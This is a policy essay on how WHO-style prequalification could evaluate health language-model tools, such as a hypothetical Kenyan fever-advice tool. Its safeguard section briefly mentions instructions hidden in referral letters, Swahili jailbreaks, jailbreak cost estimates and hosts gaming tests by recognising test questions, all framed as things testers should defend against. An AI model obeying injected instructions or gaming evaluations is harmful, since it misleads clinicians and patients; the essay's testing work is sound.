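In a draft specification, WHO (2024) described the evidence it wants from manufacturers of software that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays. The version a manufacturer tests should match the one it sells, and the manufacturer has to justify any difference. The test X-rays have to be separate from the training data, come from at least two WHO regions and include groups such as people with HIV. The manufacturer compares the software with at least three radiologists and checks both against laboratory tests for tuberculosis. The laboratory tests are needed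 because the software could agree with the radiologists and miss the same patients they do.

The studies have to be large because few people in a screening programme have tuberculosis. If 2% do, WHO's draft recommends more than 15,350 participants, of whom about 300 would have the disease. The aim is to show that the software's sensitivity, the share of tuberculosis cases it catches, is less than 10 percentage points below the radiologists'. That number of participants assumes a true gap of 1 point. WHO describes a gap of 5 points as more realistic, which would require 41,900 participants because a gap closer to the 10-point limit is harder to distinguish from one that exceeds it.

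These studies don't show whether the software improves patients' health. A clinic may gain little from software that reads X-rays well if it can't get laboratory tests for the people the software flags.

### When a new version changes the results

WHO first recommended this kind of software in 2021, after analysing three products. By June 2025, newer versions of all three were on the market.

A new version can change what a score means. *CAD4TB software updates* compared three versions of CAD4TB. At a threshold of 40, version 6 detected tuberculosis in 88.9% of people who had it, and version 7 in 66.7%. Version 7 was about as good as version 6 at telling sick people from healthy ones, but its scores tended to be lower. A clinic that updated from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have gone from missing 11 of every 100 people with tuberculosis to missing 33.

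Refusing updates can also keep a less accurate model in use. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* compared versions 6 and 7 in South Africa and Lesotho, at thresholds that caught 90% of TB cases. Version 6 wrongly flagged 45% of people without TB, and version 7 flagged 35%. Keeping version 6 would therefore lead to unnecessary tests for 100 more people out of every 1,000 screened who don't have TB.

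*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each new version as a new product. This has often not happened. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) found no earlier independent comparison of versions of another WHO-recommended product, although manufacturers regularly release updates they say perform better.

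In its draft, WHO asks manufacturers to record which version each study tested and to explain why older results still apply. WHO charges $3,300 to assess a change to a listed device, and reviewers typically have four weeks, according to WHO's *Call for Experts* (2026). WHO can delist a diagnostic test if the manufacturer fails to report a relevant change, including a software change, as RAPS reported.

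### Why a language model is harder to assess

Suppose a Kenyan company sells a tool that answers nurses' questions in English and Swahili about fever in small children. The tool uses a compressed open-weight model run by a hosting company in Nairobi.

X-ray software produces only a score, but nurses could ask the fever tool about cancer drugs and it would probably answer. The company could add a filter that rejects questions on other subjects, and testers would have to check that the filter works in both languages. Marking the answers is also harder, because two good doctors may disagree about whether a paragraph of advice is safe, whereas a laboratory can usually establish whether a patient has tuberculosis.

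Few people would want to attack tuberculosis software, but an attacker could hide instructions for the fever tool in a referral letter. The host could also change the tool's settings overnight without telling anyone.

Another difficulty is that there may be no applicant. In WHO's pilot the manufacturer submits the product, but the developer of a free open-weight model may earn nothing from clinics and have no reason to pay a fee. The company selling the fever tool would have to apply and take responsibility for a model it didn't make. In its draft, WHO already calls such components "software of unknown provenance" and asks manufacturers to track their versions and known faults. If a model is popular but no company sells a tool based on it, a donor could pay for the tests. Testers can download the weights without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

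WHO's pilot excludes software that only assists a human reader. The same rule would exclude Penda's AI Consult, because the clinician makes every decision. A scheme for language models should accept tools like this, since they are safer than tools that act alone. The testers would then need to study what clinicians do with the advice, because correct warnings are of little use if clinicians have learned to click past them.

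### Defining the product

The application for the fever tool would state who will use it, for which questions and in which languages, and whether a clinician will check the answers. It would also fix the configuration, meaning everything that could change an answer, including the weights and chat template (identified by their file hashes), the system prompt, the temperature, the filter and any medical guidelines the tool uses.

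A test is informative only about the people and settings it covers. Gaikwad gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and decades later a study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark come with a list of the languages and settings it leaves out. For instance, the fever tool's listing could include a note that nobody has tested it in Luo.

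If the company later fine-tuned the model to add Luo, the result would count as a new product. The company could reuse its paperwork, but testers would have to repeat the English and Swahili tests too, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in languages the developer didn't mean to change.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose testers ask the fever tool 300 typical questions and find no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When testers find no dangerous answers, they can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of questions, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

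Requiring a perfect result would reject some good models. A model that gives dangerous answers 0.1% of the time would give at least one in a 300-question test about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one or two failures if they ask more questions.

| Dangerous answers allowed | Questions needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
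| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Under each rule, a model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If its developer could try ten times with new questions, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40%. The scheme should therefore limit repeat applications and count earlier results.

The questions also have to differ enough from each other. If testers write 300 questions by rewording 30 cases, the result may be worth little more than 30 questions, which can only show that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 10%. Each language needs its own sample, because a model that gives dangerous answers to 2% of Wolof questions and to none in nine other languages has an average rate of only 0.2%.

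A rate just under 1% could still mean many dangerous answers. A clinic that asks 50 questions a day would get up to about 180 a year, and its clinicians would miss up to about 36 of them if they caught 80%. A national advice line that answers 100,000 questions a day with no clinician checking could give up to 1,000 dangerous answers every day, and even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100. In each language, 628 test questions may be enough for the fever tool, because nurses check its advice, but would be far too few for the advice line.

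Few models or clinicians would pass if the same limit applied to every mistake. For less serious errors, the testers could compare the tool with people, as WHO does with radiologists. Clinical officers would answer the same questions without the tool, and doctors would mark both sets of answers without knowing which was which. The tool would pass if its error rate exceeded the clinical officers' by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

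### Testing the safeguards

The 3-divided-by-*n* shortcut doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A model could resist 3,000 known attacks and fail against a new one, which anyone could then copy from the internet.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every field tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

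FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that a model should resist because other developers' defences already stop them. It suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI. A host could try to meet it by adding filters to an open-weight model, but a clinic running a model on a laptop would find that much harder. The standard is also aimed at preventing chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which matter when a company hosts a powerful model, so a fever tool could meet it and still leak patients' records.

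Testers would therefore need some attacks designed for the tool itself, such as hidden instructions in referral letters and jailbreaks in Swahili. They should also ask harmless questions about overdoses to see whether the tool refuses them. For more general testing, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces an early benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, and the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers guidance on testing safeguards against misuse. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them. Until there is one, a scheme should publish the result for each type of attack instead of combining them into one score.

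Before paying for a full assessment, the company could find some problems itself with a quick laptop check in several languages, like Gaikwad's. This could show that its tool isn't ready, but it can't replace the full test. Even if 75 representative requests produce no unsafe answers, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 4%. In Gaikwad's check, no Yoruba speaker had reviewed the Yoruba answers that the software marked unsafe.

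### Checking the host and listing the result

The tests would be of little use if the host then served a different model. Testers should therefore buy access through ordinary accounts and compare the outputs with those of the tested copy. They should not tell the host, which would otherwise have time to prepare, as Ranbaxy did when it had almost three months' notice of an FDA inspection. Comparing outputs can be cheap, since Gao and colleagues spent less than $1 on each of their tests.

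A host could still cheat if it recognised the test questions, and a developer could train a model on them. The scheme could use new questions in each round, then publish them with the model's answers and marks so outsiders could check whether the marking was fair. Some questions should look like a nurse's hurried message, with spelling mistakes, so they don't stand out from normal traffic.

The public list would give the tool's name, version, host, approved use and languages, and the listing's expiry date. It should also report the test results, because "Two dangerous answers in 628 Swahili questions" is harder to misread than a "safe" badge. FAR.AI similarly warns that its leaderboard doesn't certify even the best models as secure, and it deliberately left some attacks out of the leaderboard.

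At WHO's current rates, a company that updated its tool every month would pay $39,600 a year in change fees, and with four-week reviews the tool would be under review almost all the time. It would be better to keep a listed version available for a year while testers assess the next one. Correcting a guideline might require only a short retest, but a new base model, new compression or further fine-tuning would require a full one. WHO's draft recommends considering an FDA approach in which manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, which could speed up routine updates.

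The company should install urgent security fixes immediately instead of waiting four weeks. The scheme could give the new version a temporary listing until testers have checked it.

### Reporting harm and removing a tool

Problems that occur once in 5,000 answers will probably not appear in a test of 628 questions, but they will appear in use. If 100 clinics each sent independent reviewers 30 randomly chosen answers a year, with patients' names removed, the reviewers would have 3,000 answers. If they found nothing dangerous, this would be good evidence that the rate of dangerous answers in those clinics was below about 0.1%. The reviewers would also find mistakes that the nurses hadn't noticed, which a system that waits for complaints would miss.

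Complaints are still useful when something goes badly wrong. WHO (2025) planned to let device manufacturers report incidents directly from October 2025, through the system it uses to track substandard and falsified products. HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit that helps governments regulate health AI, is developing an early warning system for its network of regulators, which recently added Brazil, the Philippines and Zambia, according to Health Policy Watch. If a Zambian clinic reported that the fever tool had started giving wrong doses, regulators elsewhere could warn other users. But the report would have to include the tool's version and host, or regulators wouldn't know which users to warn.

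People who look for weaknesses in AI models can have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and usage rules that forbid such testing. The scheme could list a tool only if its seller and host accept reports from anyone, in every listed language, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who test it in good faith.

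When a listed tool turns out to be dangerous, the scheme can remove it from the list and donors can stop paying for it. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the scheme could publish the hashes of withdrawn files. A clinic's software could check its model file against those hashes whenever it was online and warn the staff if it found a match. Clinics that are usually offline would need a text message or a phone call.

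How quickly a clinic should stop using a delisted tool depends on the fault. If the company missed a paperwork deadline, the clinic might reasonably keep using the tool until a replacement arrives. If the tool has started recommending adult doses for toddlers, the clinic should stop using it the same day.

### What it would cost and who could insist on it

The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of testing the fever tool in two languages, with 628 questions in each. The daily rates for safeguard testing and dossier review are what WHO offers consultants who review medical devices. The hours and the clinicians' pay of $15 an hour are assumptions.

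| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | 15 minutes per question | $4,710 |
| Marking by two clinicians | 5 minutes each per answer | $3,140 |
| Testing safeguards | 20 days at $350–500 | $7,000–10,000 |
| Reviewing the dossier | 10 days at $350–500 | $3,500–5,000 |
| Total | | $18,350–22,850 |

Generating the 1,256 answers would cost about $6 even with a paid model such as GPT-5.4 mini. Management, checks on hosts and disputed marks could double the total to about $40,000 per tool. Testing 25 tools a year would then cost $1 million, or 2% of the $50 million that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have put into Horizon 1000. Using one set of questions for several tools would reduce the cost.

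Companies will apply if a large buyer requires a listing. The Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis products to many countries, is already moving toward such a requirement for X-ray software. i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) invites suppliers to apply by 31 December 2026. Those that meet the quality and technical requirements can bid in later tenders, and winners may enter the facility's catalogue.

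The Global Fund, Horizon 1000 and health ministries could do the same for language models. OpenAI shouldn't have a vote on the standard, because it would be helping to set the rules for its competitors. Donors have less influence over free models than over medicines, since a clinic can download a free model without their money. But they can still attach conditions to the money they give for the clinic's software, computers or hosting.

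Delay would be a serious problem if WHO ran the scheme at its usual pace. Health Policy Watch reports that WHO has prequalified an average of eight diagnostic tests a year since 2010. At that rate, assessing the 22 hosts of one DeepSeek model would take almost three years, by which time few people would want the model. WHO has also had to give manufacturers of molecular tuberculosis tests an extra year of eligibility for procurement under its older endorsement system because several prequalification assessments were unfinished, according to its *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* (2025).

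A scheme for language models would need several laboratories working at once, automated checks of hosts and a deadline of perhaps two months. WHO could set the medical standard and accredit the laboratories without running every test itself.

### Local developers and political rivalry

A $40,000 assessment would be a small expense for Google but could stop a Kenyan start-up from applying. JibuDocs spent only about $25,000 developing and maintaining its legal database. The paperwork is also a burden. Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues note in *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* that documenting how a health AI system was developed is expensive and difficult in poorer settings.

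In *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated*, Fischer, Lalla-Edward and colleagues support prequalification for health software but warn that it could shut out African developers, since only 2% of prequalified medicines and diagnostic tests come from factories in Africa. They propose starting with apps that guide people through HIV self-tests, which carry little risk because users get a second test to confirm the result. Three of the six researchers work at Aviro Health, a digital health company in Cape Town, so they may have a commercial interest in the outcome.

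Small companies can be worse off without a shared scheme. HealthAI's chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, argues that they have no chance if they face different rules in every country. One assessment that ten countries accept would cost less than ten separate ones. Donors could pay the fees of companies with low sales. The scheme could also test a common base model once, so that local firms building on the tested version would pay only for tests of their own changes.

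Rivalry between the United States and China could also weaken trust in the list. Chinese developers might dismiss a poor result from an American laboratory, and American officials might object if a Chinese model did well. Neither country belongs to HealthAI's formal network, although both take part in its wider discussions. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, so national institutes can share this work, but joint testing by those two won't reassure someone who distrusts both governments.

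Two laboratories in different countries could test each model with the same method. At least one of the laboratories would be in a country that doesn't sell frontier models, such as Kenya or Brazil. If the two sets of results differed, the scheme would publish both and ask a third laboratory to repeat the test. The company selling the tool would apply for prequalification, so neither the US nor the Chinese government would need to approve the application.

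### Which failures of medicine regulation would return?

This design would make a fraud like Ranbaxy's harder, because testers would write their own questions and buy access in secret. A company could still bribe a marker or give testers a better system prompt than its customers get, so the scheme would also need a safe way for employees to report their employer.

Narrow coverage would almost certainly be a problem again, since a list of 25 AI tools would cover only a small share of the ways people use language models. Testing in Wolof costs about as much as testing in Swahili, but a Wolof tool has fewer potential customers, so companies would apply for the larger languages first. Donors would have to pay directly for tests in smaller languages. Otherwise, speakers of the languages that cheap models handle worst would also have the fewest listed tools.

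The scheme would also depend on donors, as medicine prequalification does, and listings would expire if donors stopped paying for the tests. Health ministries would need to put the requirement into their own purchasing rules before the funding ended.

Many people would use unlisted models anyway, just as parents bought cough syrup that WHO had never checked. A ban on all unlisted models would be hard to enforce and could take away tools that are better than nothing. A health ministry could instead require a listed model for advice on drug doses and let clinics use any model for appointment reminders.
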